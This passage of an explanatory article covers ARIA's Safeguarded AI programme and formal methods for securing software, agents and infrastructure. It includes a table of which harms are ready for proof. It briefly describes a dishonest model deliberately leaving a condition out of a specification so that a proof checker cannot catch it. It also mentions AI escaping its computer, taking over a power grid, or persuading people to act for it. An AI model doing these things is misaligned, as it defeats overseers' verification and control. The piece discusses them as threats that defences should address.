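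The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. One planned component is a database that would accept a new fact only with a valid proof. Other components would help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in a specification. ARIA is also funding research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In 2025 Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

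The programme has funded a lot of theory, and some of those projects have closed. But in May 2026 Ammann still described the toolkit and the demonstrations as goals, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann also lists as an open question how much people can rely on AI for this work, which depends on how well aligned the AI is. This matters for the whole approach because a proof checker can reject a bad proof from a dishonest model but can't detect a condition that the model deliberately left out of the specification.

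Others have also moved towards security. According to *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), the newsletter about Guaranteed Safe AI now focuses more explicitly on AI security. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could protect the infrastructure that AI runs on. Protecting this infrastructure is a much narrower and more realistic goal than proving that an AI system will do no harm.

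### Which harms are ready for proof

Some harms already have a usable specification and world model, as the cases so far show:

| Harm | Specification | World model | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program crashes or corrupts memory | Precise | Models of the processor and operating system | Yes, for one compiled program |
| An agent overspends or contacts a forbidden host | Precise | Almost none needed | Yes, if every action passes through the filter |
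| An intruder logs in without valid credentials | Precise | Good for software, weaker for hardware and stolen passwords | Partly |
| Two aircraft collide | Distance in feet | Equations of motion, with limits on pilots and sensors | Yes, within those limits |
| Someone synthesises a known pathogen | List of forbidden sequences | Comparison of sequences | Yes, for listed sequences and close matches |
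| Someone synthesises a new pathogen | Only in words | No adequate model of infection | No, except by allowing only approved sequences |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Fairly precise | Good for the car, poor for cameras and people | Only in restricted settings |
| An AI gives harmful advice or manipulates people | Disputed | None | No |
| People gradually lose control of advanced AI | None that experts agree on | None | No |

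The harms at the bottom of the table motivated the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues expect narrow successes to be useful in themselves, and these could also reduce the larger risks indirectly. For example, an AI that can't break out of its computer or take over a power grid has fewer ways to cause a disaster. But it could still persuade someone to act for it, and no one has a world model that covers such persuasion.
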